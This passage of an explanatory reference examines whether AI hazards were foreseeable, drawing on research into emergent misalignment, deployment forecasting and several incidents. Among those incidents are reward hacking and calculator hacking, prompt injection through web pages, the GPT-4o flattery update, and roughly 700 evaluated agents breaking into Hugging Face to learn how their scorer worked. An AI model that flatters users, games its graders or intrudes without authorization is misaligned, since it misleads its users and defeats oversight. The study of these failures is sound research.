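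The loss in this example is only about a quarter of a percent. Hedden and Raghavan also call the gap in the 2021 result modest and say it appears only under particular conditions. The gap can be much larger when there are many firms and their errors are independent. Hedden and Raghavan describe a 2024 model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100% as the number of firms grows, provided that the errors have light tails. With heavy tails, hiring by independent tools becomes no better than choosing at random, because a single score that is far too high is enough to get a candidate an offer.

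Hedden and Raghavan think the dangers of monoculture are overstated. Many critics worry that a person rejected by one firm will be rejected by all the others, but if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Human recruiters also share biases, such as favouring attractive candidates, so the independent judgments that models of monoculture assume never really existed. A shared algorithm may even make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one algorithm to examine.

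The argument about exclusion depends on the number of places being fixed. It works for jobs but not for medical diagnosis, where a hospital can treat everyone it recognizes as ill. Suppose each of two hospitals misses a disease in 5% of the patients who have it. If their tools make errors independently, a patient who seeks a second opinion has a 0.25% chance of being missed twice. If both use the same tool and give it the same information, the chance is 5%. Among 100,000 such patients, 250 would be missed twice in the first case and 5,000 in the second.

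The current extent of monoculture is also hard to determine. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a 2022 study by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found that separately deployed models often give the same person the same decision. But even independent models will agree on easy cases, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how a researcher defines independence and which models and questions the researcher samples.

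When many users rely on the same or similar models, the effects may not last. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulates a freight market where prices, capacities and ratings respond to language models' choices. The models made extremely similar choices on the first day, but how long the similarity lasted depended on the market's rules rather than on the models. Other institutions may correct themselves more slowly. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) warns that if many courts relied on one system, the quality of their decisions could decline too gradually for anyone to notice, while the mistakes became precedents.

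### Known failures and new ones

The best evidence on how far developers can predict scale hazards comes from an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and deleted the old model's last reply from each. They then had a new model write another reply and counted how often it misbehaved in each of 20 known ways. After the new model's release, they compared these forecasts with how it behaved in public.

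OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, the researchers could compare the method with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts in 13 cases where a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the usual tests did so in seven. This is a good result, although for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change did about as well across all 20 behaviours. Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the results, but they had updated the method after that model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

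The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real product, which engineers can reduce. So a developer can usually estimate the rate of a known failure to within a small factor, then multiply by the number of users to estimate how many cases will occur. To that extent, the hypothesis that scale hazards stay hidden until they occur is wrong.

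New kinds of failure are much harder to predict. Calculator hacking was new when it appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of the simulated replies would have caught it before release, but they ran the search after release, and the behaviour was fairly common. They also predicted that no new misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies, and found none that did. With a billion daily replies, a behaviour just below that threshold would still occur nearly 30,000 times a day.

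OpenAI acknowledges that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Old conversations are also a poor guide to what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked. Because the simulation regenerates one reply at a time, it is poorly suited to finding harm that builds up in one person over months, or across millions of people who each received a reasonable answer.

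## Hazards that arise from unexpected generalization

Generalization is what a model does with inputs that its training did not include. Developers depend on it, since a model that handled only its training examples would be of little use. It becomes a hazard when the model carries over something its developers did not intend and someone could get hurt. For example, an AI system in a single hospital can go wrong, even with no attacker or other software involved, because its training did not determine what it should do with a patient unlike those it has seen.

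### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose a hospital describes each patient by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has chest pain. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patients. If the training data give the correct priority for 900 of them, the priority of the other 124 is undetermined. Even if the only choices are "urgent" and "not urgent", 2¹²⁴ different rules (about 2 × 10³⁷) agree with every training example. Training favours some kinds of rules over others, a tendency that researchers call inductive bias, but nobody can determine that bias from the training data.

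The hospital that supplied the scheduling agent's training data had a separate team for cardiac patients. The rules "leave cardiac patients off the urgent list" and "leave off anyone whom another team is treating" therefore give the same answers there, and more tests on that hospital's records would not show which rule the agent had learned. Testing the agent on one invented cardiac patient at a hospital without a cardiac team would reveal the difference, but someone has to think of that test.

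A model can learn the wrong goal in the same way. Suppose developers reward an agent for patients' health, which they measure perfectly, and patients in the training hospital always did better when they had surgery sooner. An agent that aimed for short waits would earn the same reward there as one that aimed for health. In a hospital where some patients need weeks of medication before surgery, the agent that aimed for short waits would send them in too early. An analyst could not have found this problem by examining the objective, because the objective has no flaw. Real objectives are proxies too, so it can be hard to tell whether a bad goal came from the objective or from generalization.

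### Predictable averages and surprising abilities

The usual evidence that generalization is unpredictable comes from the growth of language models. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's overall loss falls very regularly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A company can therefore estimate a model's loss before training it. Particular abilities did not improve so predictably. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while a version with 13 billion got 8% right and one with 175 billion got 80%.

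Ganguli and colleagues compared a model's total loss and its individual abilities to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Any one ability accounts for a tiny part of the loss, so it can change a great deal while the total barely moves. Steinhardt's principle that models tend to acquire whatever lowers the loss would suggest that they would learn addition, but not how large they would have to be.

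People may also fail to notice an ability that a model already has. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that they could get it to discuss anything with the right inputs.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that some of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. An addition usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right independently with probability q, it gets the whole answer right with probability q⁴. As q rises from 30% to 53% to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.8% to 8% to 81%, which is close to GPT-3's results. A researcher who had plotted per-digit accuracy would have seen steady progress and might have predicted the jump.

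The objection shows that some abilities were more foreseeable than they looked, but only to someone already tracking arithmetic with a suitable measure. It is harder to apply to harmful behaviour. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) note in *An Emergent Mirage* that researchers have no smooth, well-calibrated measure of how far a model's conduct departs from human values, so they can't easily check whether a sudden change in conduct was really gradual.

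### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example of unexpected generalization appeared in early 2025, after Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on computer code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour in a model fine-tuned on narrowly flawed data.

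*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a survey of experts failed to predict emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on narrowly harmful data becomes misaligned in unrelated settings. The survey's organizers pre-registered it, fixing the plan in advance, so hindsight could not influence the answers. This makes it unusually good evidence that experts did not foresee the effect. The effect may still have been foreseeable, and the rest of the paper bears on that.

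A model trained on bad medical advice could learn either a narrow rule (give harmful advice about medicine) or a general one (give harmful advice). Both rules fit the training data because every example concerns medicine. The narrow rule requires the model to behave differently on other subjects, and nothing in the data trains it to do so.

Soligo and colleagues found that models can learn the narrow rule if training penalises departures from the original model's behaviour. The general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one, so it fitted the training data better, and it held up better when the researchers disturbed the model slightly. It also had more influence on how the model handles the kind of text used in pretraining.

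This explains fairly well why training ends up with the general rule. Someone could in principle have made the same measurements before anyone noticed emergent misalignment, but they would have needed a reason to compare those two rules, and the researchers had one only because the strange behaviour had already appeared.

### Whether anybody expected it

Some people who work on AI safety were unimpressed by the experts' surprise, saying they had assumed for years that training would generalize in odd ways and that developers could be confident only that they would not get quite what they wanted. Others answered that this kind of oddity was unexpected. Older forecasts had described goals too alien for people to recognize, whereas these models behaved like cartoon villains, apparently because their training data contained so much about villains.

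The first group is right about the class of hazard, but the forecast was too general for anyone to design the test that mattered, which was to train a model on insecure code and then ask it how to make money.

Domingues and colleagues cite a closer warning, work from 2023 which found that fine-tuning, even on harmless data, could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A careful developer who had read it would have checked refusals after every round of fine-tuning. That check might well have missed emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. When Rao and colleagues gave their misaligned models a standard test of harmful requests, the results showed no strong sign of the problem.

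### How robust the effect is

Rao and colleagues also questioned how robust the phenomenon is. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, alternately on risky and sound answers to the same financial questions. During training they repeatedly asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge the replies. The risky advice made the model broadly misaligned, but about 40 sound examples seemed to reverse this, and further risky advice then had little effect.

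The sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again, so the apparent cure had depended heavily on answer length, which has nothing to do with whether financial advice is good. This is useful evidence that small details of the data matter, but it comes from one model and mostly from one set of questions, and Rao and colleagues do not claim that emergent misalignment is unreal.

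Domingues and colleagues provide broader evidence that the effect is real. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 flawed datasets and tested them on 3,202 items, leaving out any item from the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. However, they trained each model only once on each dataset, and they warn that the measured rate of misbehaviour depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. Two models with nearly the same overall rate could also misbehave in quite different ways.

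The format of the data also matters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as computer code that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Changing the format while keeping the content the same cut the rate of misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

### Looking inside the model before training

Li and colleagues argue that the effect is predictable from how the model represents text. A model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers called activations, and texts it treats as similar get similar numbers. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers averaged the original model's activations for a flawed dataset and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score how evil its answers to the prompts were.

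Answers tended to get worse as prompts got closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average Spearman correlation was −0.73, where 1 means two rankings match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The correlation for the original models was only −0.07, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning.

The researchers averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the model that gave the best correlation, and both choices probably overstate how well the method works. The automatic judge's scores also correlated only moderately (0.60) with a person's. The method predicts which questions will draw the worst answers from a model trained on flawed data, but a developer usually wants to know first whether the data are flawed enough to matter. The method also failed on small changes of wording.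 Adding a random word fragment to the end of a question could change the answers a lot, and the distance from the training data hardly predicted these changes.

Li and colleagues also disagree with Soligo and colleagues, who found that models misaligned by different datasets end up with the same internal representation of misalignment. A shared representation would let a developer watch for the same warning sign in any model. Li and colleagues found similar representations in models trained on medical and financial advice, with a similarity of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. In one test, removing the insecure-code representation from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own representation cut the rate to 1.3%.

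Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used activations for a harder problem, in which the training data look innocent. Earlier research had shown that a model can acquire a preference for pandas, for example, from data that never mention them. Neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o found anything in such data. The researchers averaged the activations for the training data, added the result to the original model's activations while it answered questions, and checked whether its answers changed.

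| Favourite named by the model | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method took about a fifth of the computing time that training would have. It did well on pandas and the UK. For Reagan it got the direction right but badly underestimated the size, and for New York City it got the direction wrong. The researchers also tried a range of strengths for the added activations and reported the best result, an advantage that a real forecaster might not have.

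Both methods need access to a model's internals, which customers who fine-tune a commercial model usually lack.

### Asking language models to forecast

Another approach, which would take fewer resources, is to show the training data to a capable language model and ask what will happen. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a given kind of misbehaviour significantly more common, beyond the drift that harmless training causes in that model.

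The final test had 426 questions about the five strongest of the 17 models and about datasets that the forecasting systems had not seen before. The answer was yes for only 95, so always answering no would be right 78% of the time. On a version with equal numbers of each answer, where always answering no would be right 50% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 51.0%, which is no better than chance.

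Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the answer was yes received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where the answer was no. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% and 30% to two cases that turn out to be yes, and 50%, 20% and 10% to three that turn out to be no. The forecaster ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The leading models ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and models asked to predict the effects of their own fine-tuning scored 0.45.

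Chen and colleagues did better with a system that splits the problem up. One language model samples the dataset and writes a short report on whatever looks corrupting, and another turns the report into scores. A simple statistical formula then combines four numbers:

- how often this kind of misbehaviour appeared in earlier training runs
- how consistently the data push the model toward it
- how strongly the data push toward misbehaviour of any kind
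- how often the model already misbehaves this way.

This system reached an AUROC of 0.80 and was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced version. If 22 of 100 questions have the answer yes, and the system makes errors at the same rate on yes and no questions, it would catch about 15 of the 22 and raise about 24 false alarms. A developer could use its predictions to decide which datasets to examine first, but would be unwise to approve a dataset because of them.

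The formula's accuracy depends mostly on results from past experiments. The researchers fitted it to outcomes from about 150 earlier rounds of fine-tuning. When they removed the record of how often each kind of misbehaviour had appeared, its AUROC dropped to 0.66, about the same as the best of the language models given only the question. When they removed the scores from reading the data instead, it dropped to 0.74. Three leading models also improved, from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76, when they could see what the same dataset had done to weaker models. Seeing a result from just one weaker model produced most of that gain.

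The benchmark measures misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match its behaviour in conversation. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear. Each dataset had only about 1,000 examples, many of them written to induce misbehaviour, and the study did not cover reinforcement learning.

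### Running a cheap experiment first

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared experiments and reasoning more directly. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and desire for power, and trained three models to show each trait, using 50 example answers. After each round, they measured how much all the other traits had changed, which they call spillover. They then asked which source of information that was easier to obtain best predicted spillover.

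| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning | about 0.35 |
| Training the same model on examples of nothing in particular | 0.34 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
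| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |

Running the experiment on another model predicted the results best. Instructing the model to show the trait takes almost no work, yet it predicted them better than Claude did, even though Claude could read the researchers' test questions and definitions and had up to three attempts at some versions of the task.

The third row makes the result less impressive. Its prediction doesn't use the trait the training was meant to produce, yet it is as accurate as the prediction from the instructions. Much of the spillover was a general drift that followed almost any fine-tuning, and one model drifted back toward its state before its developer had trained it to be a helpful assistant. A developer could measure this drift once and allow for it afterwards, but that would not reveal which effects are specific to a new dataset.

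Some specific effects would have been hard to guess. Training on cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations. It also made them less agreeable and less caring toward users, although human psychology suggests that cooperative people are agreeable and care about others. Training a model to claim that it was sentient increased its interest in preserving itself by 1.10 standard deviations.

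Hunter and colleagues used only three models from two families, did each training run once, and relied on one language model as the judge, although a second judge mostly agreed with it. Some of the traits are closely related, so part of the reported spillover is unsurprising. The example answers never expressed one trait alone, so some of the effect may come from whatever else they contained.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, found a similar gap with different methods. They trained four models on single values from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and measured the effect on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's activations as it applied each value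 to examples was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. The best possible score for this type of method was about 0.89, so most of the pattern remained unexplained.

So far, small experiments have predicted generalization better than reasoning has, and reasoning has worked best when it could draw on earlier experiments. But the experiment has to resemble the real training. When Hunter and colleagues used reinforcement learning to bring out the same traits, the spillover correlated at only 0.42 with the spillover from training on example answers.

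All of these forecasts also start with a list of behaviours to measure, so the hospital's developer would still have to think of the cardiac patient whom no separate team treats. Chen and colleagues suggest that their score for how strongly a dataset pushes toward misbehaviour in general might help predict failures that nobody has listed. They propose to test this by withholding some kinds of misbehaviour while building the system, then checking whether it still flags the datasets that cause them.

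## How well the five origins separate foreseen from unforeseen hazards

If the hypothesis is right, people should usually have described the mechanisms of objective and intent hazards before those hazards occurred, but seldom those of composition, scale and generalization hazards. Ten of the cases above allow a rough check.

### Ten cases

The table gives the origin of each hazard and the most specific level at which someone described it beforehand. "Mechanism" means a reader could have built a test from the earlier text. The coding is original to this reference, and another coder would probably change a row or two.

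| Case | Origin | Most specific level foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated claw blocks the camera so that it seems to hold a ball (2017) | Objective | Mechanism (2016) |
| GPT-5.1 uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search | Objective, probably | Class (2016) |
| Hackers have AI agents rebuild malicious software whenever a security product detects it | Intent | Mechanism (2018) |
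| Claude does most of the tactical work in an espionage campaign (2025) | Intent | Class, and part of the mechanism (2018) |
| Users make products built on GPT-3 ignore their instructions (2022) | Composition, intent | Class (1988) |
| Attackers hide instructions for AI assistants in web pages | Composition, intent | Mechanism (2023) |
| Attackers can register package names that models invent | Composition, intent | Mechanism (2023) |
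| ChatGPT mishandles some conversations with people in distress | Scale | Class |
| A model fine-tuned on insecure code gives harmful answers on other subjects (2025) | Generalization | Class |
| Models trained to cooperate become more willing to help with harmful requests (2026) | Generalization | Mechanism, in outline (2023) |

Someone had described the mechanism beforehand in two of the four cases that involve only an objective or an attacker's intent, and in three of the six others. Both rates are 50%, so the hypothesis fails here by the standard set at the start, which was that it fails if the two rates are about equal.

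A hand-picked sample of ten can show a pattern but not measure its strength. If another coder judged that the 2018 forecast captured the mechanism of the espionage campaign, the rate for objective and intent would rise from 50% to 75%. The sample has only one scale case, partly because it is hard to say when a scale hazard first occurs. For example, Kleinberg and Raghavan described the problem with shared hiring algorithms in 2021, but nobody can date the first harm. The sample omits the Uber crash because none of the five origins fits it well. One factor in that crash was the engineers' decision to turn off the emergency brake.

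The origins differ more clearly in timing. Amodei and colleagues described robots that disable their own sensors before anyone had trained the claw, and Brundage and colleagues described self-altering malware years before Anthropic reported it. The people who described attacks using hidden instructions in web pages and package names invented by models already had models on which they could try these attacks.

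### Two cases with mixed origins

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. The company describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so anyone who knew about the new signal could have predicted more flattery. The update also included fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of each user. OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own. Its early assessment is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been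 limiting flattery.

As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose training favours whichever of two replies has the higher weighted score. The main signal gives an honest reply 7 and a flattering one 5, while user feedback gives the honest reply 6 and the flattering one 9. If feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply scores 7 − w and the flattering one scores 5 + 4w, so the honest reply scores higher as long as w is below 0.4. Say w starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each add 0.15. Either change alone brings w to 0.35, and the honest reply still scores higher, by 6.65 to 6.4. Both together bring w to 0.5, and the flattering reply scores higher, by 7 to 6.5.

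OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. But no pre-release test measured it. The usual tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The users' approval was weak evidence, because flattery wins approval. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and now says this was the wrong decision.

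So people had foreseen the class of hazard, and its mechanism was easy to derive, but they missed its severity, which depended on how strongly the changes would combine and on who was using the product. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports 500 million weekly users. Many had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year before.

The other mixed case occurred in July 2026. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked. Their objective gave them a reason to cheat, shared software let them work together, and their number turned a familiar kind of cheating into a large attack.

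### Attention

Which hazards people foresaw may have depended on what they were looking for, not on the hazards' origins. OpenAI says that in early 2025 the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, which helps explain why it had no test for flattery.

Differences in attention alone could produce the pattern that the hypothesis predicts. Suppose researchers examine 80 of 100 intent hazards and 20 of 100 composition hazards, and correctly describe half of those they examine from each origin. They will have foreseen 40 intent hazards and only 10 composition hazards, even though their success rate on the hazards they examined was the same for both origins.

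*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence of what people have been looking for. By March 2025 its database held 1,612 risks from 65 published classifications. The original documents presented 34% of these risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and the rest were unclear or ambiguous. They placed 13% before an AI system's release and 62% after it. These figures count against the simplest version of the attention explanation, since writers have not neglected accidents or hazards that appear only in use.

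The finer categories support it better. Cyberattacks and weapons appear in 57% of the documents, and AI systems that pursue goals that conflict with people's appear in 48%. Risks from interactions among several AI systems, the category closest to composition, appear in 5%, or about three documents.

The risks people write about also differ from the incidents that get reported. The AI Incident Database collects press reports of harms and near misses involving AI. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, classified a random sample of 200 entries and found that most of the harm was unintentional. Errors, malfunctions and biased outputs played a part in 89 incidents. The comparison is loose, because Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, while Hoffmann asks whether someone meant to do harm. It still suggests that writers give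 deliberate harm disproportionate attention. The gap may be larger than it appears, since journalists prefer striking stories and the database probably misses many less dramatic accidents.

A researcher could separate the effect of attention from that of origin by counting the publications about each hazard in the years before it occurred, then comparing hazards that had received about the same amount of attention. If people had still described intent hazards beforehand more often than composition hazards, origin would matter apart from attention. Until someone does this, attention remains a serious alternative to the hypothesis.

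### Vague forecasts, hindsight and forgotten failures

A forecast can be so broad that it counts as correct whatever happens. The table avoids the worst of this problem by counting only mechanisms, but a mechanism can also be vague. For example, "agents will tamper with whatever measures them" covers many different tricks.

Researchers could measure vagueness by giving readers an old forecast and a mix of real incidents and plausible invented ones, then asking which incidents the forecast describes. A forecast that fits 90% of the real incidents and 80% of the invented ones is only about 1.1 times as likely to fit a real incident as an invented one, so a match is almost no evidence of foresight. A narrower forecast that fits 10% of the real incidents and 0.5% of the invented ones is 20 times as likely to fit a real one. If forecasts about objectives and attackers turned out to be mostly vague,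 their apparent success would do little to support the hypothesis. The 2018 malware forecast would probably do well on this test because it named both the tool and the procedure.

Hindsight is harder to remove. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper on predicting where AI systems will succeed or fail, distinguishes explaining a failure afterwards from anticipating it. Its example is a robot that fails to deliver a parcel. An engineer can nearly always explain such a failure once it has happened.

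Looking back on the flattery case, OpenAI treats the testers' remark that the model felt slightly off as a hint of something important. Perhaps it was, but testers may say similar things about many updates that cause no trouble. We can't judge how informative the remark was without knowing how often they make it. OpenAI also conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals in the Hugging Face incident could have prompted a faster response.

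Hindsight should make hazards of every origin look foreseeable, so it can explain a difference between origins only if it affects some more than others. It may well do so, because a story about a thief or a badly chosen target is easier to tell than one about two hospital databases. Forecasts recorded in advance would settle whether hindsight explains the difference. The pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment is a good model, but similar surveys would be needed for hazards of the other origins. If experts predicted objective hazards no better than generalization hazards, hindsight would be the better explanation. It would also help to have old texts coded by people who do not know which hazards later occurred, which was not possible for the table above.

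The table also starts from hazards that occurred and looks back for forecasts, so it leaves out forecasts that have not yet come true, such as a cleaning robot being used to carry a bomb to a finance minister.

An example shows why the omission matters. Suppose attackers cause 20 incidents and combinations of software cause another 20. Forecasters had published 200 detailed predictions about attackers, of which ten came true, and 20 about combinations of software, of which five came true. Someone who starts from the incidents finds that people foresaw 50% of the attacks and 25% of the software problems. Someone who starts from the forecasts finds that 5% of the predictions about attackers came true and 25% of those about software. The forecasters were better at predicting software problems, and they foresaw more attacks only because they made ten times as many predictions about them.

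A fair test would take a dated set of forecasts, give each a deadline, and compare success rates by origin. The AI Risk Repository is a natural place to start, though many of its entries are probably too general to score. The test would also have to allow for forecasts that failed because developers acted on them, as may have happened with the prediction that models would learn to hide their reasoning.

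### Competence and incompetence

Whether a hazard comes from a system's competence or its incompetence might separate foreseen from unforeseen hazards better than the five origins do. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, which applies to AI a method engineers use to estimate the risks of nuclear plants and spacecraft. In hazards of competence, a system succeeds at something people do not want, while in hazards of incompetence, it fails at something they do want.

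Wisakanto and colleagues argue that hazards of competence are often harder to predict. Developers have standard measures, such as accuracy and robustness, for how often a system fails at a defined task, but no such measure exists for all the harmful ways a capable system might reach a goal. They also expect hazards of competence to cause the larger harms.

Their claim conflicts with the hypothesis, which implies that hazards of objective and intent should be among the hardest to foresee, because they mostly involve a system that does something well, such as earning points or writing malicious software. The ten cases support neither side. The claw, the calculator trick, the malware, the espionage campaign and the cooperative models look like hazards of competence, and someone had described the mechanism in advance in three of those five. The two kinds of hidden or overriding instruction, the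 invented package names and the conversations with people in distress look like hazards of incompetence, and someone had described the mechanism in advance in two of those four.

Emergent misalignment could fall on either side of this division, since the model may be failing to give good advice or succeeding at giving bad advice. The claw is ambiguous in the same way, because it fails to grasp the ball but succeeds in fooling the raters. Anyone who uses this division has to decide what the system was trying to do, which is often disputed.

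Wisakanto and colleagues also slightly weaken their own claim. They sort risks by whether people are aware of them and understand them. Among the risks that people both know and understand, they list systems that exploit their reward functions in "unintended but predictable ways". Such a system succeeds at something its makers do not want, so it is a hazard of competence by the paper's definition.

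The disagreement shrinks if "harder to predict" refers to listing every hazard rather than forecasting any single one. A developer can measure how often the hospital agent misjudges an invented patient. Listing every way the agent could raise its count of operations is much harder, and METR could hardly have listed all the ways GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. The division is more useful for deciding how far to trust a set of tests than for deciding whether, or when, somebody could have described a particular mechanism.

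### Where the information lies

This reference suggests that the five origins reflect a single variable: where the information needed for a forecast lies and when it becomes available.

| Origin | What a forecaster needs | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The specification, including what training rewards | Before anyone builds the system |
| Intent | What people want, and what they can reach | The motives, long ago; the routes, once someone connects the system to others |
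| Composition | A list of the connected parts and what each one does | At installation, or only during use if an agent chooses its own tools |
| Scale | How many people will use the system, who they are and what for | Partly before release, from population statistics; the rest afterwards |
| Generalization | The trained model, or a similar one | After training, or after a cheaper trial run |

A mechanism becomes foreseeable when the last fact it depends on becomes available. Suppose the hospital agent's developers set its objective in January, finish training it in March and connect it to the hospital's records and mail in June. By September they know that 300 hospitals will use it. From January, an analyst could predict that the agent would postpone long operations. From March, she could find out that it leaves cardiac patients off the urgent list. The misread blank field and the doctored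 referral letter would become foreseeable in June, and the overcrowded surgical centre in September.

If this is right, the order of the origins usually holds, but not always. A composition hazard in a product with a published list of parts could be foreseeable earlier than an objective hazard in a product whose maker keeps its reward signals secret. The original hypothesis would be wrong about both cases.

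The account explains some of the awkward rows in the table. Lanyado could describe the attack on invented package names because the models and the registries' rules were open to anyone. Researchers had seen refusals weaken when they fine-tuned earlier models in 2023, so people could have foreseen that cooperative training might have the same effect. The calculator trick probably came from an objective, yet nobody described it beforehand. A forecaster needed the finished model's replies, and an automated search of them would have found the trick before release.

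The flattery case gives the account mixed support. OpenAI knew before training that it was adding a reward for users' approval, so it could have predicted the mechanism. Outside analysts had much less information, because OpenAI did not announce the update in advance and concedes that it put too little about the changes in its release notes. The same objective hazard was therefore foreseeable to OpenAI before it was foreseeable to outside analysts, as the account predicts.

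The severity depended on the finished model and on how people had recently begun to use ChatGPT. OpenAI could have had both kinds of information before April 25, but it did not test for flattery. The account gives the order in which the facts became available, but not why the company missed them, which is better explained by where it directed its attention.

The Hugging Face incident is a closer fit. The incentive to cheat followed from the objective, and METR had documented this class of hazard two months earlier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's May 2026 report covered 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The cooperation between agents was newer. OpenAI called the episode the "first known case" of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization, according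 to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. It would have been hard to predict what so many agents would do together before anyone had run them together.

Cases that were not used to develop the account are a better test of it. Hoffmann describes harms that come from using a working system in an unsuitable setting, and says people often overlook them because the effects of introducing AI are hard to anticipate. For example, Starbucks used an algorithm to assign shifts based on predicted customer numbers, which gave staff constantly changing schedules, often at short notice, and weekly hours that varied dramatically. Chicago's police installed a system that listens for gunfire. Over six years, it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers became slower to respond to emergency calls.

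In both cases, much of the information needed to predict the harm existed before the system went into use. A manager could have worked out from the algorithm's objective that schedules would vary with customer numbers. In Chicago, someone could have compared the expected number of alerts with the number of officers, although estimating the alerts might have required a trial in one district. These harms seem to have been foreseeable but unforeseen, though hindsight may be affecting that judgment.

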